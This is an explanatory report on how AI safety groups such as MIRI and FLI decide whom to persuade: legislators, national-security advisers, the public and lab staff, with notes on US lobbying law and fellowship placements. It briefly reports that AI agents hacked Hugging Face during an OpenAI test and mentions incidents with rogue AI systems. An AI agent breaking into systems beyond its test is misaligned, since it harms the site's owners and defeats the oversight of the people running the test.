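# How AI Safety Groups Choose Their Audiences: National-Security Advisers, Lawmakers and the Public

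## Whom do AI safety groups try to persuade, and what do they ask for?

AI safety groups are non-profits and campaigns whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. They expect the danger to grow as companies get closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all mental tasks. The groups differ considerably on how severe the danger is. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined nineteen other organisations in telling Senate leaders that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that has worried about the problem for over two decades, goes much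 further and holds that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers never intended. Both groups could point to an incident that summer, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during an OpenAI test (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

AI safety groups are small. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Aguirre heads, describes itself as the largest AI think tank in the world and says it has just over 35 full-time staff. The groups cannot pass laws or sign orders, so they have to persuade officials who can, or people those officials listen to, and they cannot reach everyone at once.

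### The audiences

The most direct way for AI safety groups to get binding rules for AI companies is to persuade legislators and their staff. After a member of Congress introduces a bill, a committee rewrites it, both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and companies must then comply. Members handle dozens of subjects and leave most of the drafting to aides, so a group that convinces one aide on the right committee may get a sentence into the text. But a bill can fail at many points in this process. In mid-September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government stop a model's release. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026)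 thought it unclear in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election.

Safety groups can also work through state legislatures, because few companies can afford to stay out of a large state. This is why the groups closely watch federal "preemption", the overriding of state law. Both the Senate draft and a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included it, and the House draft would have suspended state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the House plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

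The executive branch is an attractive audience because it can act quickly, without a new statute. Presidents, ministers and agencies already hold powers over procurement, trade and enforcement, and persuading a handful of officials may be enough to change how they use those powers. However, a successor can undo the changes just as quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements for AI developers, and President Trump rescinded the order.

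Policy advisers are people whose judgement decision-makers rely on, such as staffers, cabinet aides, think-tank specialists and former officials. They do not approve policy themselves, but they influence it when a senator or minister who cannot check a technical claim asks them whether to take it seriously. An adviser who is convinced can vouch for the claim as a trusted insider, which no outside group can do. MIRI has particular hopes for advisers with national-security experience.

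Influencing policy through the general public takes more steps. People must come to worry about AI, and worry enough that it affects how they vote or whether they call their representative. Politicians must then notice, and someone must write the bill. Polls often show that people are worried about AI, but the later steps depend on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns when nobody has prompted them.

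Staff at AI companies can change their company's rules without a new law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how researchers inside the leading labs have won computing power for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The article also reports the standing objection that such work gives the companies respectable cover while they race ahead. Staff can help efforts to pass laws too, because they see what outsiders cannot. The case made in the September letter to the Senate rested partly on whistleblower accounts.

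### From incident reports to a worldwide halt

The smallest requests are for information. Incident reporting means a company tells the government when a system misbehaves, and whistleblower protection stops the company from punishing an employee who reports the problem before the company does. An official can ask companies for reports, and some will agree. The signatories of the September letter acknowledged that voluntary agreements had brought progress, but objected that companies decide how far those agreements go.

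The groups generally need a legislature to make reporting or testing compulsory across the industry. The letter's signatories mainly demanded binding safety standards set by the government. They also asked for mandatory audits by independent evaluators, covering models that companies use internally as well as those they release. They wanted federal law to set a floor that states could exceed, and they called the whole package a minimum.

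FLI's list from the same month is longer. Aguirre asked every country to require licences both before development and before release, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. He also wanted governments to shut non-compliant companies out of their markets and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. An adviser or agency head cannot create a new crime, or pass the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also stop advanced development until the new regulator was running and had clear rules.

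MIRI makes the most sweeping demand, that the major powers shut down frontier AI development (the building of the most capable systems) worldwide. As an interim step, it asks governments and labs to set up an "off-switch", meaning the controls over computing hardware and the agreed procedures they would need to halt development if they later decided to.

One reason a larger request can call for a different audience is that the first audience may lack the authority to grant it. Congress can stop laboratories in California but has no power over those in China, so a worldwide halt needs heads of government and diplomats. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Aguirre writes, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A group that wants a worldwide halt may therefore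 persuade a dozen foreign ministries and still have to persuade the US government.

The other reason is conviction. An official can approve a reporting form without believing that AI could cause extinction, but is unlikely to close down a vast industry without believing it. MIRI fears that ordinary bargaining would leave such a law with no force unless legislators understood the danger. A fair reply is that modest measures have a real chance of passing now, and a campaign focused only on a moratorium may miss that chance. In practice, people support both. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, for example, signed the September letter in his own name, although nothing in it comes close to a shutdown.

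### Insiders and outsiders

The groups also differ in how they try to persuade their audiences. The insider approach uses private briefings, memos, expert posts and trusted relationships with officials, while the outsider approach uses the press, public campaigns, protest and elections.

For years, almost all AI safety advocacy came from insiders, people who worried about AI and took jobs in the labs, in government or at think tanks. Transformer credits them with real results. Britain's AI Security Institute hired leading researchers from AI companies to test the companies' models, and other countries copied it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 included transparency rules and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the law. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, called the insider approach "expert-driven,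 slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, said its demonstrations were often very small because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025, a few activists went on hunger strike to protest against AI companies rather than any government, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

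Insiders usually keep inside the Overton window, the range of proposals that can be made in public without being dismissed as extreme, because an official who feels ambushed may not offer a second meeting. Outsiders, by contrast, can talk about extinction from the start. A failed march is visible to everyone, but a clumsy private briefing may end a group's access to an official without anyone else learning of it, and a successful one is nearly as hard to verify. Many groups use both approaches. For example, a campaigner can brief a legislator privately and publish that legislator's signature on a statement the same day.

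### What American law allows

In the United States, a group's legal form limits whom it may address and how much it may spend doing so. Many groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide for Congress, explains that a charity may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent. In reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that charity status limits the institute's work in Washington.

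The Internal Revenue Service defines lobbying as contacting legislators or their employees about legislation, or urging the public to do so. Asking an executive body to take action of its own does not count. For example, the Alliance for Justice, which advises non-profits on these rules, says an immigrant-rights group would not be lobbying if it wrote to a president-elect asking him to reverse an executive order. A safety charity could therefore spend a year pressing the White House to order incident reporting without using any of its lobbying allowance, but money spent asking a Senate aide to put the same requirement into a bill would count against it.

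Charities other than churches and private foundations can choose a test with fixed numbers. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a sliding scale: 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year. For a budget B between $1.5 million and $17 million the limit works out as

L = $225,000 + 0.05 × (B − $1,500,000).

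A charity that spends $10 million may therefore spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying. The limit for "grassroots" lobbying, which works through the public, is a quarter of that, or $162,500. Spending above either limit is taxed at 25%, and a charity that normally exceeds either one by more than 50% loses its tax exemption. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test, according to a 2012 estimate that Chung cites. The rest are subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do. Private foundations generally pay a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying, which probably steers their money towards research and education.

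So a charity can approach the executive branch while using little or none of its lobbying allowance, but asking citizens to write to Congress counts against its smallest allowance, the one for grassroots lobbying. Teaching the public about AI risk doesn't count toward the limit as long as it stays educational. The line between education and lobbying isn't sharp, though, and a message that was educational can count as lobbying once the idea it supports becomes a bill. Food & Water Watch's web page *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is a clear case of grassroots lobbying, since it provides a ready-made letter urging members of Congress to support the Sanders bill.

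A group that wants to lobby without a ceiling can instead organise under section 501(c)(4) as a "social welfare" organisation. According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its primary activity and may do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. However, donations to it are not tax-deductible. Many causes therefore have one organisation of each type, an arrangement the Supreme Court endorsed in 1983. The lobbying organisation often has "Action" in its name, as does the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which signed the September letter.

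Groups that want to influence elections can use a third form, the super PAC. This is a political committee that may spend without limit to support or defeat candidates but may not give them money or coordinate with them (Congressional Research Service, *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*, 2024). It can accept unlimited donations from individuals, companies and unions, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors (FEC, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*), so a British campaign cannot fund one. The safety side's main network combines these forms. Public First Action is a non-profit that received $40 million from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and it works alongside one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026).

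### From 2023 to December 2026

Before 2023 most of this work was technical or private. MIRI, which had mostly done research, began to scale that back in late 2020 and turned to communications and governance in 2023, the year of Biden's order. In August 2025 technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs, with more than $100 million. The opposing coalition also widened. In March 2026 FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. After the summer's incidents, reports of the Senate draft, the joint letter and the Sanders bill all appeared within ten days in September, before the talks stalled. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence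 and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). By mid-October it was telling labs to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). AI-focused super PACs on both sides spent $72.3 million on the November midterms, by Gage's count. Later that month, after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence "is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman asking how many more warnings it would take. At the start of December 2026 the groups were still asking Congress for binding standards.

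## How does a group decide which audience comes first?

For most of its history, MIRI spoke to technical people who might do alignment research. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024.

Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but that the events of 2023 had made it more hopeful about government action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the most viewed page on the magazine's site for a week, and according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened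 by asking everyone for their probability of doom. These events show that officials were curious, but not that they were ready to act. Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan looked worse.

### MIRI's argument, premise by premise

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, put policymakers and their staff first in a strategy she published in May 2024, because they can enact the rules MIRI wants. That choice follows almost directly from MIRI's request for a worldwide halt. A group that wanted one company to test its models differently could start with that company.

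Duleba then argued that approaching policymakers alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because some of them cannot verify MIRI's claims or reason deeply about them. That is surely true of some policymakers, but a group planning its outreach would need to know how many, and whether they defer to somebody else or ignore the subject. Duleba gave no figures. The expense is easy to believe, since Congress has 535 voting members with their own aides, and MIRI's communications team had only about seven people at the end of 2025.

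So MIRI also has to reach the people who advise policymakers. Duleba was hopeful about those who think clearly and carefully about risk, particularly people with national-security experience. For her hope to be justified, people with this background would have to judge unfamiliar risks better than other advisers do and end up agreeing with MIRI, and politicians would have to take their advice. An adviser who has spent a career thinking about rival states might reason carefully and conclude that the United States should build superintelligence first.

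Duleba didn't expect to convince most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and she didn't think MIRI needed to. This looks risky, because a senator who hears an alarming claim about AI will naturally ask a well-known AI scientist about it. The adviser MIRI persuaded must then explain why the scientist disagrees.

The general public matters because elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. This is the easiest of the premises to test against the record of past laws. Duleba added that public discussion of MIRI's proposals helps even if the proposals are not universally popular. That is a separate mechanism, because a proposal can become familiar enough for a senator to mention without having majority support in any poll.

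Finally, MIRI wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers. Duleba thought they were its strongest advocates and the hardest for the other side to win over, which is again an empirical claim. She also wanted them to put MIRI "on trial", because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard. This second reason is more a rule of conduct than a prediction, but it also helps the other audiences. A Senate aide who can't check a technical argument can at least ask whether competent critics have tried to break it.

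### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay well inside the Overton window. She refused for three reasons. Many other organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something weaker in public, so few people were speaking candidly. She also thought audiences tuned out ordinary political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Her most important reason was that a demand as large as MIRI's would fail unless people heard the full case for it.

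The argument about an empty niche seems to have been central to how MIRI saw itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recounts how its author, while making AI grants, asked MIRI what it had that groups with better-credentialed staff and more famous spokespeople did not. MIRI answered "moral clarity". But the argument cannot guide the whole movement, because it works only while other groups keep up the moderate conversations. The claim about numb audiences may hold for television viewers but not for Pentagon analysts, who read dry memos as part of their job, and Duleba offered no evidence for either group. The argument from the size of the demand is strong for a worldwide halt but weak for a smaller demand such as incident reporting.

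MIRI applied the policy to its short printed material too. In the first heading of a September 2024 briefing, MIRI (2024) wrote that superintelligence poses "an imminent risk of human extinction". Duleba accepted that some people would take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it, but thought a reputation for straight talk mattered more. MIRI still welcomed smaller steps. In November 2025 its governance researchers praised the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that fell far short of a halt.

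Duleba also wrote that her team would not invest in grassroots organising or protests, which did not suit its strengths and which other groups were already pursuing. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI was already short of his time and energy. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities either, because the ones that worried MIRI most could not be shown in a demo, and by the time they could, she wrote, it would be too late. That may be right about the worst abilities, but lesser ones turned out to matter a good deal. When MIRI wrote in late 2026 that a global conversation on AI had begun, it pointed to a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, along with a resignation from Anthropic and calls from inside the industry for a possible slowdown.

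### What readers objected to

MIRI also posted the strategy on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. One reader asked how the team would learn what security officials doubted and how it would get its material to them. The reader suspected that MIRI would do better to talk to such officials regularly and note which points convinced them. A member of the communications team replied that MIRI was recruiting test readers from suitable backgrounds, and that the team would mostly leave it to others to deliver the material. When the reader asked for details, the staff member politely declined to give any.

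Discretion can be reasonable here, since an official may not want anyone to know about a meeting. Still, the objection pointed to a real gap. Duleba named op-eds, podcasts, press interviews, books, videos and possibly film as channels, all of which suit a general audience much better than a former arms-control official. She also conceded that MIRI found it hard to measure how well any of them worked. In December 2025, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats were effective (MIRI, 2025).

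In the same fundraising appeal, MIRI partly answers the reader's question by explaining that its president Nate Soares, Bourgon and its governance researchers had held most of the conversations with policymakers and national-security professionals. That month MIRI (2025) announced that Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, had joined the governance team. Abeyta could presumably tell his colleagues a lot about how such officials think.

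Other readers thought the message itself was wrong. One commenter under MIRI's post put the chance of AI catastrophe this century below 20%, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless there was a global pause. The commenter complained that MIRI relied on analogy and made few predictions about what would happen before the disaster, so nobody could test its arguments. Someone replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 can be easier to predict than the weather in two months. Another reader countered that climate scientists with a forecast for 2100 nearly always have one for 2040 too.

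MIRI's September 2024 briefing gives the critics some support. In it, MIRI would not rule out superintelligence within a year or two, and said it would be surprising if it took several more decades. That range is so wide that more than two years without superintelligence hardly tests the forecast. Former intelligence officers are likely to raise the same objection, because their work trained them to ask which warning signs should appear first.

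Another complaint was that MIRI neglected the technical readers who were supposed to scrutinize it. According to this critic, people posting in their spare time were out-arguing MIRI's full-time staff. If so, an aide looking for expert criticism of MIRI would have found plenty of it and too few replies from MIRI.

### The book and the treaty

Duleba's plan included "a short, powerful book for general audiences". Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The book went to the public and to security advisers at the same time, because MIRI had sent advance copies to former officials and asked them for endorsements.

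MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes four former security officials who agree with the book to very different degrees. Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control at the National Security Council under President Obama, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. R.P. Eddy, a National Security Council director under President Clinton, told people to read it and demand guardrails, but said he would keep betting on humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said readers need not agree with its predictions or remedies to find it thought-provoking. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

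Only Wolfsthal plainly accepts the book's central claim. MIRI also chose whom to ask, so the list is weak evidence of what security professionals in general believe. It does show that a few respected ones were willing to endorse a book with a very blunt title, which surprised people MIRI knew in Washington. Under the LessWrong copy of the endorsements post, one reader argued that endorsements are extremely weak evidence that a book is correct. Someone replied that they might not tell LessWrong readers much but should count for a lot with an initially sceptical newcomer. A busy adviser is more like that newcomer than like a LessWrong reader.

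Serving officials were more cautious. Many of the members of Congress, executive-branch officials and staff who discussed the book with MIRI declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private. By December 2025 several members had told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and in January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. The book also gave foreign-policy specialists a reason to take up the subject. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, relaunched a podcast with *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in which Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States and China might stop superintelligence together. All this shows that the book drew attention, but MIRI acknowledged that it remained to be seen how much would turn into action.

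An official who finishes the book convinced will want to know what to do next. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Abeyta, proposed an answer in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, countries would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust each other, they would also track AI chips and check how owners used them. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, in which governments first build an off-switch and then probably use it. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) concede in their July 2026 version of the treaty that the political will for such an agreement does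 not yet exist.

MIRI has meanwhile put more effort into reaching the public. It budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI hopes people who come for those subjects will stay for the long-term risks. In the same newsletter, MIRI advertised a protest march in San Francisco and urged readers to contact their representatives, although two years earlier Duleba had ruled out investing in grassroots work.

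In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans to run it in cinemas and at outdoor sites in New York. On LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the advert never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought the advert was fine because many people already distrust AI companies, but neither had data. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum had already asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other groups, and hoped for concrete answers. MIRI had set a target of $6 million and reported raising just over $1.8 million.

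### Comparing the public, policymakers and lab staff

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, often compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. A group can compare audiences in the same way. Scale is how much would change if the audience were persuaded, neglectedness is how little effort already goes into persuading it, and tractability is how much progress an extra dollar or hour would bring. The ratings below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

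| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Attitudes can move; the effect on policy is uncertain |
| Policymakers and their advisers | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high for a group that can get meetings |
| Staff at AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low, because commercial incentives get in the way |

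Policymakers score well because there are few of them and each has power. But they are less neglected than the public, since think tanks, fellowships, AI companies and groups such as ControlAI, which briefs legislators directly, already compete for their time. MIRI's argument for bluntness amounts to a claim that one message was neglected within this audience, since many people were talking to Congress about AI but few were telling it about extinction. Neglect alone is a poor reason to pick an audience, though, because other groups may have tried to reach it and given up after making no progress.

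Lab staff are the most puzzling case. A few hundred people make most of the decisions about how companies build the most advanced systems, so persuading them could matter enormously. But they already know the arguments, and many work on safety full-time, so they don't need another briefing on the problem. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution.

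Pressure from staff seems to have delayed some of the work without stopping the race to build more powerful models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated that summer's incidents, partly in response to calls for tools to slow down automated AI development. But OpenAI also said that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

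Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a dissent that Bourgon printed with his 2024 update. She wanted MIRI to aim technical, preferably empirical, research at government science advisers, regulators and lab decision-makers, and she expected more from the labs than from regulation over the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, Congress has not passed binding standards, so her doubts about quick regulation seem right, at least for federal law. It is harder to say whether more research would have had more influence on the labs.

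Lab staff can also help persuade people outside the labs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in a headline that Coxon's resignation had propelled AI risk "into the Public Eye". A safety group could therefore do more good by helping worried employees speak to officials and reporters than by trying to convince the employees who remain.

How the public ranks depends heavily on whether officials respond to public opinion, which political scientists dispute. Suppose a group has a fixed sum to spend. Let *B* be the amount by which briefings would raise the chance of a law, and let *A* be the amount by which a public campaign would raise it if officials followed opinion completely. If they follow it only to a degree *r*, between 0 and 1, the campaign is worth *rA*, and the public should come first only when

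*r* > *B* / *A*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that briefings would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a law and the campaign could add as much as 1 point. The public then comes first if *r* is above 0.2. At *r* = 0.5 the campaign is worth two and a half times as much as the briefings, and at *r* = 0.05 it is worth a quarter as much. Two people who agree on how well adverts change minds can therefore disagree about whether to buy them if their estimates of *r* differ.

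If *r* is low, policymakers and their advisers come first and lab staff probably second. Staff would lose much of their value as messengers to the public, but they could still testify to a Senate committee about what they had seen. Cinema adverts would be hard to justify. The book would be easier to justify, because members of Congress and former generals read it themselves. If *r* is high, the public may come first. Briefings also become easier to arrange, because a legislator whose voters already ask about AI has a reason to take the meeting.

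A low *r* would also weaken MIRI's plan. Without voters pushing for a halt, the plan would depend almost entirely on convincing advisers, especially those with security experience, who would then have to convince the people they serve. Duleba gave less evidence for that step than for almost any other in the strategy.

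## Why and how do they court national-security specialists?

The national-security community includes current and former officials, officers and analysts in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and arms control, and related think tanks. MIRI put its hopes in these people because they have experience preparing for rare, severe dangers. No two countries have exchanged nuclear strikes, but governments have paid people for decades to work out how an exchange might begin and how to prevent it.

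In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Safety groups would welcome officials treating AI this way. An adviser with a career in nuclear strategy could have learned this caution, but could also have concluded from the Cold War, as some people did, that losing to a rival was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

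Security advisers also have access to the executive branch, which can act before Congress does. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) worried that events would overtake ordinary policymaking. *Defense in Depth*, the plan they wrote for the State Department, assigned the tasks for the next one to three years to the executive branch and left Congress to set up a regulator and liability rules over a longer period.

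The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already has the legal power to enforce export controls on AI chips, so an official who wants to keep advanced AI away from hostile states can start by enforcing them better.

Security also gives Republicans a way to voice concern about AI in public. Most are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to President Trump, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). But Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Trump-endorsed Republican, has co-sponsored three export-control bills and one that would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. In June 2026, about a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, he introduced a bill that would require companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches.

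### Placing specialists in government offices

Moran is also hiring a fellow to work only on AI. Irwin found no other House member who directly employed such a person, since most aides who handle AI also cover several other subjects. An organisation that can supply a trained specialist and pay the salary can therefore offer something many offices want.

The best-known supplier is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes Horizon's next fellowship class, which will train remotely and part-time from January to March 2027, learning how the federal government operates and how to write memos and analyse policy. The fellows will then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of technology experts. Horizon matches them with host offices, and placements start by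 the summer. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people who already have policy experience in executive-branch offices as quickly as possible.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship grew out of a programme run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon's first class had 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity. In a recent job advertisement, it reported more than 80 full-time placements since 2022, with another 35 fellows due in 2026. A large majority of its alumni stay in policy or public service, so an office may keep a fellow's expertise long after Horizon stops paying for it.

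The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Others went to the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls", and another studied export controls at the bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

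The most suggestive case is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While a Horizon fellow worked in his office, his staff and Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff drafted letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. An aide's influence is usually hard to measure because the legislator might have acted anyway, and Banks might well have, since plenty of Republicans want to keep chips from China.

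Horizon also isn't a safety group in the ordinary sense, since it says it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs. Some of its fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic claims about AI. A funder who worries about AI catastrophe is betting that technically skilled people will tend to take the risk seriously once they are in government, though some won't.

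### Paying for expertise at think tanks

A funder can also pay for analysts at a think tank that officials already trust. The analysts write reports, testify to committees and answer questions from aides, and some eventually take government jobs.

All of this happened quickly at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month,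 unlike in a donor-funded fellowship. The Trump administration later rescinded the Biden rule on chip exports.

Matheny went on to run the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the Pentagon since the early Cold War. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risk, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. That September, a RAND official made six policy recommendations in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October, and Cruz wrote that it included all six. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, meant this as an accusation, but a safety group could read his letter as a record of unusually fast success, though the order lasted less than fifteen months.

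Other think tanks came to the subject from traditional defence work. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) began studying AI on the battlefield in 2017, according to its *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI*. It then advised the State Department on AI in nuclear command systems before moving on to the technology's wider risks. IST also runs a task force on protecting AI companies from the most capable foreign spies. The charity Founders Pledge gave the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) $156,770 to improve how the government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI, according to the charity's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*. In a November report, CNAS (2025) said that loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats "demand serious attention from policymakers and national security experts". An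 official can treat that statement as routine analysis when it comes from CNAS, though it would sound alarming from a protest group.

### Politico's reports and the charge of hidden influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. As Lazzaro (2023) recounted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had one of the fellows. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had another, who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico's Brendan Bordelon followed this with a story in December on RAND's part in the executive order and another in February 2024 on growing lobbying by groups worried about AI catastrophe.

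Some of the critics feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would constrain AI companies immediately. According to the conservative magazine The New American, the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench a few large, well-funded firms because only they could cope with it. Lazzaro called the influence covert.

An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that host offices alone direct the fellows' work. RAND's spokesman said the think tank's job was to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). RAND also said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions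 of Biden's executive order, whereas Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

The charge of secrecy is fairly weak. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay for fellows in government, and Open Philanthropy had published the names of its first 15 fellows and the $2,869,940 grant that paid for the programme. Still, a notice on a foundation's website does little to inform a visitor who meets a senator's aide and doesn't know who pays the aide's salary.

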